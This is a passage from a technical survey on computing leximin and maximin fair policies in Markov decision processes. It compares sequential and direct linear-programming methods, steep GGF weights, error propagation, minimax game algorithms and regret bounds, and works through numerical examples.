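A common mistake is to fix everyone whose return equals r in the solver's solution. Every x from 1/6 to 3/4 satisfies maximin. If the solver returns x=1/6, A and C both have a return of 1. Fixing both leaves only B to improve, but B already has the most it can get while A keeps 1. The result is (1, 3.33, 1), whose second-smallest return is 1 instead of 2.4. If the solver returns x=3/4, the same mistake fixes B and C and gives (4.5, 1, 1). The simplex method makes such ties likely because it returns a corner of the set of optimal solutions, and here the only corners are 1/6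 and 3/4.

### Testing who is blocked

The most direct test maximises the return Vₖ of one beneficiary k while the others keep their guarantees. If the maximum is r, then k is blocked. The planner only has to test beneficiaries whose return equals r in the current solution, and can skip anyone whose return rises above r during another beneficiary's test.

*Telecommunications Network Design and Max-Min Optimization Problem* (Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski, 2004) compares two ways of organising these tests. The planner can test all the tied beneficiaries before solving the next maximin program, or stop at the first blocked one and solve the next program immediately. Stopping early takes less computation if beneficiaries are blocked one by one, but more if many are blocked at the same level.

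A single extra program can also replace all the tests of a stage. *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and b-Matching Games* (2024) points to a method by Freund and colleagues that finds a solution in which only the blocked variables stay at the maximin level. For a decision process, the planner multiplies all visits by a common factor α ≥ 1, gives each unfixed beneficiary a bonus eᵢ between 0 and 1, and solves

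maximise Σᵢ eᵢ subject to Vᵢ ≥ α·r + eᵢ for every i not yet fixed, and Vⱼ ≥ α·tⱼ for every j already fixed,

with the starting probabilities in the flow constraints also multiplied by α. Dividing the visits by α gives an ordinary policy in which beneficiary i gets at least r + eᵢ/α. A large α can turn even a tiny possible improvement into a full bonus of 1, while a blocked beneficiary's bonus has to be 0. In the first stage of the example, the bonuses are 1 for A and B and 0 for C.

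The method that needs the least computation uses the dual variables, which the solver computes anyway. Each constraint r ≤ Vᵢ has a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, and the multipliers add up to 1. By duality, the weighted average Σ λᵢ·Vᵢ cannot exceed r under any policy that keeps the earlier guarantees. If λᵢ is positive, raising Vᵢ above r without letting anyone else fall below r would push this average above r, so beneficiary i is blocked. In the example, the first-stage multipliers are (0, 0, 1), even if the solver returns x=1/6, and the second-stage multipliers are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so two programs are enough.

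A beneficiary with a zero multiplier may still be unable to improve. Suppose a fourth beneficiary, D, also gets 1 from both actions. The solver may put the whole multiplier on C, even though D cannot improve either. The planner then fixes only C, and the next program gives r=1 again with a positive multiplier for D. The planner has to solve one more program, but the answer is the same.

The table shows how many programs each method needs for ten beneficiaries in two opposite cases, assuming all unfixed beneficiaries tie in every maximin solution.

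| Method | All ten blocked at once | One blocked per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Test every tied beneficiary | 11 | 65 |
| Stop at the first blocked one | 20 | about 43 on average |
| One extra program per stage | 2 | 20 |
| Dual multipliers | 1 to 10 | 10 |

Real problems can be close to the first case. Ogryczak and colleagues used multipliers to divide the capacity of a 16-node network among all 120 pairs of nodes, and needed only 12 stages. The first stage fixed 63 pairs at a flow of 5.3, and the last fixed a single pair at 82.1. The computation took 0.2 seconds.

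### Maximising the Lorenz totals in order

The direct method in *On Direct Methods for Lexicographic Min-Max Optimization* (Ogryczak and Śliwiński, 2006) maximises sums of the smallest returns. Let Lₖ be the sum of the k smallest returns. The method first maximises L₁, then maximises L₂ without lowering L₁, and so on. Once L₁, …, Lₖ₋₁ are at their maximum values, raising Lₖ means raising the k-th smallest return, so this order of maximisation gives the leximin optimum without having to identify which agents are blocked.

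The deviational constraints from the previous section make each stage linear. With thresholds t and gaps g, stage k is

maximise k·tₖ − Σᵢ gᵢₖ subject to l·tₗ − Σᵢ gᵢₗ ≥ Lₗ* for every l < k,

with gᵢₗ ≥ tₗ − Vᵢ and gᵢₗ ≥ 0 for every l up to k, and with the flow constraints. Lₗ* is the optimal value from stage l. In the service, the stages give L₁=1, L₂=3.4 and L₃=5.8. The first stage may return any x from 1/6 to 3/4, but the second leaves only x=0.4, whichever solution the first one returned.

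The direct method always takes n stages, and the last one needs all the thresholds and gaps of the deviational model. Ogryczak and colleagues therefore expect the sequential method to be faster on convex problems, where one stage often fixes several beneficiaries.

Śliwiński (2024), in *Efficient Approximation Methods for Lexicographic Max-Min Optimization*, keeps the programs small. After stage k, the planner deletes that stage's gaps and threshold and instead requires each beneficiary to get at least the smaller of their current return and the threshold tₖ. This keeps Lₖ from falling. Śliwiński presents the method as an approximation, but it is exact for stochastic policies. If two policies both reach the maximum L₁, …, Lₖ, their average does too, which is possible only if the same beneficiaries hold the k lowest returns under both. The leximin optimum therefore satisfies the new bounds.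 The argument relies on averaging, so it does not cover deterministic policies.

### When the policy may not randomise

Deterministic stationary policies do not form a convex set, so a stage of the sequential method may have no blocked beneficiary. In an example from Ogryczak and colleagues, two options give two beneficiaries (1, 3) and (2, 1). Suppose these are the two actions of a one-state service. Both have a minimum of 1, but each beneficiary gets more than 1 from one of the actions, so neither is blocked. Randomising between the actions could give both beneficiaries 5/3, but without it the sequential method has nobody to fix. A planner who fixes whoever is at 1 in the solver's solution may end with (2, 1), although leximin ranks (1, 3) higher.

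The direct method handles this case correctly. L₁ is 1 for both actions, and L₂ is 4 for the first and 3 for the second. The deviational formula gives the sum of the k smallest returns for any return vector, whether or not nearby vectors are achievable. The planner can therefore add the 0–1 variables that switch actions on and off and leave the rest of the method unchanged, although every stage then becomes a mixed-integer program.

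The optimal return vector may also no longer be unique. For example, two deterministic policies with returns (1, 3) and (3, 1) are tied under leximin. Two different vectors cannot tie for the optimum on a convex set, because their average would rank above both.

Śliwiński tested the direct method on a problem with this kind of difficulty. The planner had to divide network capacity among services and send each service along a single path, which requires 0–1 variables. On six networks, average times were 2–8 seconds for 30 services and 154–235 seconds for 50. Maximising only every second Lorenz total reduced the times for 50 services to 23–55 seconds. Replacing the earlier constraints with simple bounds reduced them to 1.3–5.4 seconds. With these bounds, the worst-off tenth of the services lost nothing measurable on average, and the worst-off half lost at most 0.8 per cent of their total.

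### Very steep weights

A planner can also compute leximin with a single program by using a GGF whose weights fall steeply enough. In the service, the second weight only has to be more than 1.5 times the third.

For any polytope, there is a finite ratio between successive weights that makes the GGF optimum leximin-optimal. The polytope can be divided into cells in which the order of the returns stays the same. Every GGF is linear within a cell, so its maximum over the whole polytope is at one of the finitely many corners of these cells. The leximin optimum is also one of these corners, and it is ahead of any corner with different sorted returns at the first rank where they differ. Let d be the smallest of these leads, and let D be the largest amount by which any other corner is ahead of the leximin optimum at a later rank. If each weight is R times the next, all the later weights together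 are less than 1/(R−1) times the weight of the deciding rank. The leximin optimum therefore has the highest GGF score if R is at least 1 + D/d.

For the service, d is 1 and D is 3.6, so this bound gives 4.6, which is higher than necessary. The required ratio can be far larger. A second service, adapted from a construction by Abernethy and colleagues, has two actions that yield (0.001, 0.001, 1) and (0, 2/3, 2/3). Leximin always takes the first action, because it gives the worst-off beneficiary 0.001 instead of 0. A GGF does so only if R is above about 665. The planner would need d to choose R, but finding d requires information about the corners that is not available before the problem is solved.

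Choosing a very large R to be safe causes numerical problems. Suppose R is a million in the original service and the weights add up to 1. Moving from x=1/6 to x=0.4 then raises the score by only about 0.0000014, and solvers commonly treat differences around 0.000001 as zero. The solver could therefore stop at x=1/6, the mistake the steep weights were supposed to avoid. With ten beneficiaries, even R=100 makes the first weight 10¹⁸ times the last, while ordinary floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits. Ogryczak and colleagues give a similar warning about methods that rescale outcomes to turn leximin into a single sum.

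A smooth alternative is to minimise the exponential loss, e^(−cV₁) + … + e^(−cVₙ), in which the lowest returns dominate when c is large. In the original service, the minimum is at about x = 0.4 + 0.04/c, which quickly approaches the leximin optimum as c grows. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the solution converges to leximin on every polytope as c grows. They also prove that the two smallest returns fall short of their leximin values by at most about log(n)/c, but that the third can fall short by much more. In the second service, the third return is about 0.69 with c = 10 and about 0.97 with c = 100, compared with 1 under leximin.

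### The minimum plus a small share of the average

A simpler fix for maximin's ties is to add a little of the average return. Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, maximise

minᵢ Vᵢ + (ε/n)·(V₁ + … + Vₙ)

for a very small positive ε, and call this regularised maximin fairness. It takes one linear program, which is the maximin program with an extra term in the objective. The solution is always Pareto-optimal, because a policy that gave somebody more and nobody less would have a higher average and at least as high a minimum.

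With two beneficiaries and a small enough ε, the criterion agrees with leximin, because only one return is left to maximise once the smallest has been maximised. With three or more beneficiaries, the criterion and leximin can differ. In the service, the minimum is 1 for every x from 1/6 to 3/4 and the average rises with x, so the criterion selects x=3/4, with returns (4.5, 1, 1), while leximin selects (2.4, 2.4, 1). The criterion is a GGF that gives every rank except the lowest the same weight, ε/n, so transfers between A and B do not change the score as long as C remains the worst off.

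The two rules also agree if some Pareto-optimal policy gives everyone the same return, because that policy is then the only maximin solution. This happened in one of Zhang and Shah's tests on a factory with four work cells and 20 units of resources. Their policy gave each cell 250.6. The policy with the largest sum gave the cells between 117.4 and 444.1, and its total was only about 3 per cent higher.

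ε must be small enough not to affect the minimum. In the second service above, the action that pays (0, 2/3, 2/3) has the higher average, and the criterion selects it once ε exceeds about 0.009. The worst-off beneficiary then gets nothing. Ogryczak (2008) similarly warns that adding the average may disturb the maximin model, and argues that the only consistent refinements are leximin and, more practically, an OWA with decreasing weights.

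### How errors carry over to later stages

The stages so far have been solved exactly, but in practice solvers stop within some tolerance, and the sequential method can then fail. Hartman and colleagues give the example of dividing one unit between two people. The maximin value is 0.5, but suppose the solver returns 0.49. Each person can then reach 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so neither appears blocked, and the method may never end. If the solver instead returns a value that is too high, such as 1.000001 for the first stage of the service, the second stage has no solution, because C always gets exactly 1.

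The direct method always ends, but an error in an early stage can greatly affect later ones. In the second service, a first-stage error of 0.001 allows the action with returns (0, 2/3, 2/3). The next stage selects it because it gives the second-worst-off beneficiary 2/3 instead of 0.001. The third return falls from 1 to 2/3, a drop more than 300 times the original error. It is debatable whether this outcome is worse, since leximin gives up almost 2/3 for B to secure 0.001 for A.

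Abernethy and colleagues prove that, on any polytope, such effects disappear once the tolerance is below a threshold that depends on the polytope. This result covers every discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, but it can fail for curved convex sets. They construct one with the leximin optimum (0, 0, 1) for which every positive tolerance allows an output whose largest return is 3/4 rather than 1. Decision processes with infinitely many actions can have curved achievable sets, so the theorem may not apply to them.

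Errors in the model are a separate problem, because they change the polytope itself. Suppose C gets 1 from both actions of the original service, but the planner estimates from data that C gets 1.01 from "serve A" and 0.99 from "serve B". C's estimated return now rises slightly with x. The maximin solution is unique, at about x=0.749, so exact leximin must select it. The true returns are then about (4.49, 1.00, 1) instead of (2.4, 2.4, 1). If the two errors are swapped, leximin selects about x=0.168, and the true returns are about (1.01, 3.33, 1). A one per cent error in C's rewards therefore determines whether the policy favours A or B, even though the policy cannot affect C's true return.

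A planner can protect against this by letting each Lorenz total fall slightly below its maximum in later stages. With a slack of 0.02, the direct method ends close to x=0.4 despite the error. The same slack does not help the sequential method, because it has already fixed B along with C. A moderate GGF is also robust here, selecting x=0.4 under the first pair of errors for any ratio R between about 1.52 and 198. Weights steep enough to imitate leximin on a harder problem would therefore also reproduce its sensitivity to noise.

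### What approximate leximin guarantees

These effects make it hard to define what it means to be close to leximin. Hartman and colleagues consider two obvious definitions and reject both. Suppose the leximin optimum is (1, 2, 3) and the planner accepts an error of 10 per cent. Under the first definition, a policy is close if its sorted returns are each at least 90 per cent of these, such as (0.9, 1.8, 2.7). But lowering the smallest return to 0.9 might also make (0.9, 1000, 1000) possible, which is far better. Under the second definition, each return must be at least 90 per cent of the best one possible once the smaller returns have been lowered by 10 per cent. The second-smallest return must then be at least 900, which rules out even the exact optimum (1, 2, 3).

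Their own definition compares policies in pairs. A policy with sorted returns v is approximately leximin-optimal, with a factor α and an additive error β, if no other policy has sorted returns u such that, for some rank k,

u₍ᵢ₎ ≥ v₍ᵢ₎ for every i < k, and α·u₍ₖ₎ − β > v₍ₖ₎.

In words, no policy can substantially raise the return at one rank without lowering the return at a lower rank. The exact optimum always meets this condition. With α=0.9 and β=0, the mistaken result (1, 3.33, 1) does not, because (2.4, 2.4, 1) has the same smallest return and a much higher second-smallest return.

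Hartman and colleagues prove that if each stage of the direct method is solved to within a multiplicative factor α and an additive error β, the final policy satisfies the definition with factor α²/(1−α+α²) and additive error β/(1−α+α²), regardless of the number of beneficiaries. For α=0.9, the final factor is about 0.89. If the solver makes only additive errors (α=1), the final additive error is still β.

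This is consistent with the second service, where a small error grew more than 300 times, because the two results measure closeness differently. Abernethy and colleagues compare each sorted return with the return at the same rank in the leximin optimum, so (0, 2/3, 2/3) falls 1/3 short of (0.001, 0.001, 1) in the largest return. Under the pairwise definition, (0, 2/3, 2/3) is acceptable with β=0.001, because the first action improves the smallest return by no more than β and lowers the second-smallest. The theorem therefore rules out large missed improvements, but does not guarantee returns close to the leximin ones.

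*Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) uses another definition, which requires only that the policy's return vector be at least as good under leximin as α times that of any other policy. It shows how to find such a policy when no return is negative, using a solver that only needs to maximise weighted sums of returns to within the factor α. The result covers Markov decision processes because a lottery over deterministic policies has the same returns as some stationary stochastic policy.

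The factor α is the same as the solver's, but the definition is weak when α is below 1. Any policy that reaches a positive maximin value satisfies it, because its smallest return is higher than α times the smallest return of any other policy. Both (1, 3.33, 1) and (4.5, 1, 1) pass with α=0.9, and even with α=0.99. With α=1, the definition becomes leximin, and Hartman and colleagues prove that an exact solver for weighted sums is enough to find the optimum in polynomial time. In a decision process, a standard single-reward algorithm can serve as that solver.

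## Replacing one large program by many ordinary decision problems

The linear programs so far have a variable for every state and action, so they are too large to build when there are millions of states. Algorithms for a single reward can often handle processes of this size, and some don't require known transition probabilities. A planner can use these algorithms for a fair objective by exchanging the order of a maximum and a minimum.

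### The minimax exchange

The GGF is the smallest weighted sum of the returns over all permutations of the weights. Averages of permuted weight vectors can be included as well, because an average of several sums is never below the smallest of them. Let Λ be the set of all these averages, that is, the convex hull of the permuted weights. For maximin, Λ consists of all nonnegative weight vectors that add up to 1. The exchange is

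max over π of min over λ in Λ of λ·V(π) = min over λ in Λ of max over π of λ·V(π),

where λ·V stands for λ₁·V₁ + … + λₙ·Vₙ. The left side is the best GGF score. On the right, λ is fixed while the planner chooses a policy, so the inner problem is an ordinary decision process with the single reward λ₁·r₁(s,a) + … + λₙ·rₙ(s,a).

The right side cannot be smaller than the left, because λ·V(π) is at least the GGF of V(π) for every λ in Λ. Solving the inner problem for any weight vector in Λ therefore gives an upper bound on the best GGF score. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the lowest of these bounds equals the best score. The theorem requires a payoff that is linear in each side's choice, and each side must choose from a closed, bounded, convex set. The set of return vectors and Λ both qualify because they are polytopes. The theorem does not apply directly to action probabilities, because returns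 are not linear in them.

In the service example with the steep weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), the minimising vector is λ = (6/35, 9/35, 20/35), the same weights that the dual variables of the permutation program gave. Both actions then have a weighted reward of 1.6. Moving a little weight from B to A would raise the weighted reward of "serve A" above 1.6, and the reverse move would do the same for "serve B", so the value is 1.6, as before.

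The two fixed actions tie for these weights, and an ordinary solver returns one of them, with a GGF score of 8/7 or 6/7. Every mixture of the two is also optimal for these weights, but only x=0.4 is optimal for the GGF. The right weights therefore give the optimal value but don't identify a fair policy.

### Averaging the policies

One remedy is to adjust the weights over many rounds and average the policies. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a repeated game. In each round, a learner solves the ordinary problem for the current weights, and a regulator then shifts weight towards whoever is doing badly. The regulator uses a no-regret algorithm, meaning its average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights in hindsight.

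The average policy is nearly optimal if the regulator's average regret is small. With an exact inner solver, the learner's weighted return in each round is at least the optimal GGF score, because the maximum weighted return under any weight vector is an upper bound on that score. The regulator's best fixed weights in hindsight would have reduced the average weighted return to the GGF of the average return vector. That GGF is therefore below the optimum by at most the regulator's average regret, plus any error from the inner solver.

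Eaton and colleagues use the game for maximin over demographic groups, where each state can belong to many groups. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are about a million intersectional groups. For small processes, their bound on the running time is polynomial in the number of states and in the logarithm of the number of groups, and that logarithm is about 14 here. The regulator needs a solver that finds the worst-off group without listing them all.

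The experiments used a simpler version, fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of the other's past choices. It is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. On a small network of nodes with three groups, the policy with the largest total reward moved to a well-connected node and stayed there. Fictitious play gave every group an average reward of at least 0.04 after a few iterations.

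Eaton and colleagues warn that the individual policies in such an average can be very unfair. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) gives the same warning about its own guarantee, which covers only the average over time. In the service, one policy always serves A and the other always serves B. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a single fair policy, but this may be impractical with large neural networks. The planner would then have to pick one policy at random for each run, which is fair only on average.

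Eaton and colleagues suggest penalising each policy's shortfalls without crediting surpluses elsewhere. But a penalty on max(0, α − Vᵢ), where α is the required return, is not linear in the visits, so the learner's problem is no longer an ordinary decision process.

### Growing a small game

Zhang and Shah's 2014 algorithm solves the same kind of game without making many small changes to the weights. One player chooses a deterministic policy and the other chooses a beneficiary. The payoff is that beneficiary's return plus a tiny fraction of the average return, as in their regularised maximin criterion. The full game has far too many policies to list, so the algorithm starts with a small part of it.

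Line 1 picks a random beneficiary and a policy that maximises this beneficiary's return. The loop in lines 2–9 then enlarges the game. Line 3 solves the current game with a small linear program, which gives probabilities p for the policies, probabilities q for the beneficiaries and the value V\*. Line 4 finds the best policy against q in the whole decision process by solving an ordinary decision problem with the reward Σᵢ (qᵢ + ε/n)·rᵢ. Line 5 adds this policy to the game if its payoff exceeds V\*.

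Line 6 finds the beneficiary who does worst under p, which only requires comparing n numbers, and line 7 adds this beneficiary if the payoff is below V\*. Line 8 computes the payoffs for the new pairs. If the game has not changed, the loop ends at line 9, and line 10 returns the mixture p.

The table shows a run on the service that starts with beneficiary A. The values leave out the tiny share of the average.

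| Round | Policies in the game | Beneficiaries in the game | x | Value | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | serve A | A | 1 | 6 | B |
| 2 | serve A | A, B | 1 | 0 | serve B |
| 3 | both | A, B | 0.4 | 2.4 | C |
| 4 | both | A, B, C | 0.75 | 1 | none |

In round 3 the game happens to reach the leximin optimum because C has not yet been added to the game. Adding C lowers the value to 1, and the small weight on the average then leads to x=0.75.

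The loop must end, since there are finitely many deterministic policies and beneficiaries. The solution of the last small game also solves the full game, because neither player could gain by switching to a strategy left out of the small game. The method extends to a GGF if the second player chooses permutations of the weights. Line 6 then only requires sorting the returns under p.

However, line 10 contains a mistake. Zhang and Shah average the policies' action probabilities state by state, which is correct when there is only one state but not in general, as the earlier example with "go" and "stop" showed. The planner should average the policies' occupancy measures instead. The linear program that Zhang and Shah suggest for line 4 already provides them.

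The experiments compared the algorithm with the single linear program on the factory from the previous section, using a 2.4 GHz computer. Each cell of the factory has a high or low task level, and each action moves one unit of resources between neighbouring cells or changes nothing.

| Cells | Resources | States × actions | Time, linear program | Time, game | Smallest return, linear program | Smallest return, game |
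|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 70,000 | 68.22 s | 11.43 s | 157.67 | 154.24 |
| 4 | 20 | 300,000 | 22.39 min | 35.27 s | 250.59 | 239.87 |
| 5 | 10 | 400,000 | 89.77 min | 48.56 s | 104.33 | 97.48 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 million | no result | 4.98 min | no result | 189.62 |
| 6 | 18 | 50 million | no result | 43.36 min | no result | 153.63 |

With five cells and ten resources, the game was about 110 times as fast, but its smallest return was 6.6 per cent lower. The loss comes from solving line 4 approximately, since with exact best responses the algorithm would find the same optimum as the linear program. Zhang and Shah used a method that relies on the structure of the factory and a simplified value function. If this method misses a policy that would improve on the current mixture, the loop ends too early.

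They attribute the speed largely to the same approximation, so the test doesn't measure how much time the exchange would save with an exact inner solver. The approximation also affects their stopping rule, which ends the loop when the payoffs from lines 4 and 6 differ by less than a chosen tolerance. This tolerance bounds the loss only when the best responses are exact, because with approximate ones the payoff from line 4 may be below the true optimum.

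### Maximin without a model

Zhang and Shah's planner knows the transition probabilities. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn a maximin policy from experience alone. They start from the dual of the maximin linear program:

minimise Σₛ μ(s)·v(s) subject to v(s) ≥ Σᵢ wᵢ·rᵢ(s,a) + γ·Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a)·v(s′) for every s and a,

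with nonnegative weights wᵢ that add up to 1. For fixed weights, this is the standard linear program for the values v(s) of an ordinary decision process. The program thus performs the exchange, choosing the weights that make the best weighted return as low as possible. Park and colleagues prove that this best return, L(w), is convex and piecewise linear in the weights, so a gradual search for the minimum cannot get stuck in a local one.

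They illustrate the problem of ties with one state and three actions that give two beneficiaries rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The optimal weights are (1/2, 1/2), so the first two actions each have a weighted reward of 1.5 and the third has 1. An ordinary solver therefore chooses one of the first two, which leaves one beneficiary with nothing. The maximin policy chooses each of the first two with probability 1/2.

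Park and colleagues get this policy from the weights by adding a bonus for randomness, α times the entropy of the action probabilities. The best policy for given weights is then unique and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q is the estimated weighted return including future bonuses. In the example, each of the first two actions has probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2α))), or about 0.498 for α=0.1. The bonus also makes L smooth, which makes the weights easier to adjust.

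The bonus breaks ties in its own way, though. It selects x=0.5 from the many maximin policies in the service, because the policy is most random there, while leximin selects x=0.4 and regularised maximin selects x=0.75. With the steep GGF weights, the bonus leaves the optimum at exactly x=0.4 for any α up to about 0.7, because the score has a kink at x=0.4.

To update the weights, Park and colleagues make 20 copies of the current network and train each briefly with slightly different weights. They estimate L for each copy, fit a straight line through the results and move the weights in the direction that lowers L. But the slope of L with respect to wᵢ is Vᵢ, beneficiary i's return under the best policy for w. A planner who records each beneficiary's return separately could therefore estimate the slope without any copies.

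In a maze task, Park and colleagues' agent had one item of type 1 and three of type 2 to collect, with each type treated as a beneficiary. Their method reached returns of (0.96, 2.88) out of a possible (1, 3), compared with (0.76, 2.56) for Q-learning on the average reward. A single policy can collect every item, so the task tests how well the method learns rather than how it handles conflict between beneficiaries.

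Traffic lights do involve a conflict between roads. At a simulated junction with heavier traffic from the north and south, the worst-off road's return was −1,455 with the method and −2,397 with Q-learning on the average return. Returns measure waiting time, so closer to zero is better. The method learned weights of 0.43 for the north road, 0.30 for the south, 0.15 for the east and 0.12 for the west.

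### Regularising both sides of the game

Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, remove the copies. Their method, ERAM, updates the policy and the weights together, and uses the current returns directly to set the new weights:

new wᵢ is proportional to wᵢ^β · exp(−(1−β)·Vᵢ/τ), with β between 0 and 1.

Low returns raise a beneficiary's weight, and the exponent β prevents sudden jumps in that weight. The formula comes from giving the weights their own entropy bonus, with strength τ, which keeps them from concentrating on one beneficiary. A variant, ARAM, shifts weight towards beneficiaries whose rewards tend to rise with those of the worst off.

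The table shows the worst-off return in three versions of the traffic task, and the training time for the largest version. GGF-PPO and GGF-DQN are deep-learning methods by Siddique and colleagues, used here for maximin. GGF-PPO gives all the weight to whoever is currently worst off, and GGF-DQN tries to maximize the smallest return in each run.

| Method | Four roads | Four roads, uneven traffic | Sixteen lanes, uneven traffic | Minutes, sixteen lanes |
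|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1,160 | −2,696 | −15,043 | 365 |
| ERAM | −1,387 | −2,732 | −17,334 | 356 |
| Park and colleagues | −1,681 | −3,510 | −23,663 | 1,125 |
| GGF-PPO | −1,731 | −3,501 | −21,663 | 394 |
| GGF-DQN | −1,838 | −3,053 | −17,792 | not reported |
| Q-learning on the average | −2,774 | −4,245 | −27,499 | not reported |

Compared with Park and colleagues' method, the new methods cut training time by about two thirds and the number of network parameters by about 95 per cent. ERAM and GGF-PPO use the same algorithm for the policy, so the difference between their scores probably comes from the weights. GGF-DQN optimises a different objective from Park and colleagues' method, but did better than it in both tasks with uneven traffic.

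Byeon and colleagues also prove that ERAM's final policy converges, so the planner doesn't have to average earlier ones. The number of samples needed per state and action grows linearly with the number of beneficiaries.

This theorem is weaker than it looks because it requires a very large τ. For the service with γ=0.9, τ must be at least about 6 million, while no return can exceed 60 before normalisation. The weights in the solution are then equal to within about 0.001 per cent, so the theorem guarantees convergence to a policy that nearly maximises the average return plus the entropy bonus. Byeon and colleagues note that the solution approaches maximin when both bonuses are small, but their convergence condition rules out a small τ. In their tests on small random processes, ERAM did approach the maximin value, up to a gap that depended on the bonuses, so it may well converge under weaker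 conditions than the theorem requires.

### Regret bounds for unknown processes

A planner who doesn't know the transition probabilities has to try unfamiliar actions, and some of these will turn out badly. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) bounds the resulting regret for episodes of H steps, where regret is the gap between the welfare of the best policy and that of the policy actually used, summed over T episodes.

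The algorithm is optimistic. It counts the observed transitions and keeps a set of transition models consistent with the counts. Before each episode, it searches for the model in this set and the policy that together give the highest predicted welfare, and then follows that policy. If the prediction was too high, the episode provides data that correct the model. Otherwise, the policy was already close to optimal.

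With S states and A actions, the regret for the minimum and for a GGF whose weights sum to 1 is at most of order H²·S·√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. This bound guarantees an average regret per episode below ε after about H⁴·S²·A/ε² episodes, a number that quadruples when the number of states doubles. Mandal and Gan also give a lower bound of order √(HSAT), which follows from the case where all the beneficiaries have the same rewards.

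The upper bound doesn't grow with the number of beneficiaries, n. In the main version of the problem the rewards are known, so only the transition probabilities have to be estimated, and all the returns depend on the same ones. An error in the model changes the minimum, or a GGF, by no more than the largest error in any single return. Mandal and Gan's bound for the product of the returns, by contrast, grows exponentially with n.

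For a GGF, Mandal and Gan's search for the optimistic model takes n^O(n) time because it uses one constraint for each permutation. It seems possible to avoid this with the assignment program of Tu and colleagues, which replaces the n! constraints with n². The rest of the method would still work, so the running time should become polynomial in n.

Mandal and Gan also consider a weaker kind of regret for maximin, based on the minimum of the beneficiaries' total returns over all episodes. It suits beneficiaries who stay for the whole period and care about their totals. In the service, a planner could then serve A throughout some episodes and B throughout others. The regret falls to order H·S·√(AT) if n is at most S²A/log A. The algorithm treats the exchange as a game between one learning algorithm that chooses policies and another that chooses weights.

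Cheung instead studies a single endless run and applies a concave welfare function to the average rewards realised so far. At each step, the function's slopes at the current averages measure how much welfare would rise if each beneficiary received a little more reward. These slopes serve as weights on the rewards, and an optimistic algorithm for ordinary decision processes finds the policy. If the function is, for example, a smoothed GGF, a beneficiary who has fallen behind gets a larger weight.

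Changing the policy whenever the weights change would waste time if the process has to travel between locations to serve different beneficiaries. Cheung constructs examples in which frequent switching and long stays both increase the shortfall, and about √T switches in T periods is best. The average shortfall in these examples is at least of order 1/√T, even if the planner knows the transition probabilities. The algorithm therefore keeps its current policy until the accumulated change in the weights exceeds a threshold, or until it has doubled its data on some action.

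In this setting, the diameter D replaces the horizon. D is the expected time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. Cheung compares the algorithm with the optimum of a linear-programming relaxation, which no policy can exceed on average by more than a term proportional to D/T. For a GGF whose weights add up to 1, this term is 2D/T for any number of beneficiaries.

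*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning with Vectorial Feedback and Complex Objectives* (Cheung, 2019) uses the Frank–Wolfe method to set the weights. The usual analysis of that method requires a smooth welfare function, and the minimum and the GGF are not smooth. The version titled *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* allows other methods for setting the weights and any concave welfare function with bounded slopes, which includes the minimum and the GGF, although Mandal and Gan write that Cheung's objective cannot express their fairness measures.

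### Samples for every weighting at once

Newer results count how many observations a planner needs if it can sample the outcome of any action in any state. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, asks how large a dataset must be to provide a policy within ε of the optimum for every weighted sum of n known rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, the answer is

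(S·A·H³/ε²) · min{S, log(e·n)}, with H = 1/(1−γ).

The last logarithm is 3.3 for ten beneficiaries and 7.9 for a thousand. Such a dataset also helps with the GGF. If the planner has a policy within ε of the best one for every λ in Λ, the minimax theorem implies that some mixture of these policies is within ε of the GGF optimum. To find that mixture, the planner still needs estimates of each beneficiary's return under each policy.

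Policy-gradient methods, which improve a parametrised policy directly, have much steeper bounds. *Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needs about n⁵/ε² simulated runs to get within ε of the best value of a concave welfare function. Going from three beneficiaries to ten would multiply that number by about 400. One difficulty is bias in the gradient, which arises because the weights depend on expected returns that are estimated from a limited number of runs. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) controls this bias by combining estimates from batches of different sizes, and reaches the optimal order of 1/ε² without additional assumptions.

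The table compares the bounds that state their dependence on the size of the process. For discounted problems, H stands for 1/(1−γ).

| Result | Quantity | States and actions | Horizon | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and Gan, minimum or GGF | Regret | S·√A | H² | no growth |
| Mandal and Gan, minimum of totals | Regret | S·√A | H | no growth up to S²A/log A |
| Byeon and colleagues, regularised maximin | Samples | S·A | H³ | n |
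| Wang, all weighted sums | Samples | S·A, or S²·A for very large n | H³ | log n, then no growth |

### Which methods extend to leximin

The planner can extend Zhang and Shah's algorithm to leximin by running it in each stage of the progressive filling algorithm, with the small linear program in place of the large one. The small program's dual variables give weights for both fixed and unfixed beneficiaries, so finding a new policy remains an ordinary decision problem. The planner keeps the policies from earlier stages in the game. In the service, the second stage again gives A and B weights of 0.4 and 0.6. With these weights, both actions have a weighted reward of 2.4, no other policy does better, and the small program returns x=0.4.

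This requires an exact inner solver, because with an approximate one the planner may wrongly conclude that a beneficiary is blocked. The repeated game of Eaton and colleagues allows a different minimum for each group, so it can also handle the guarantees. But its solutions are approximate too, so errors from one stage carry over to the next, as they do with linear programs.

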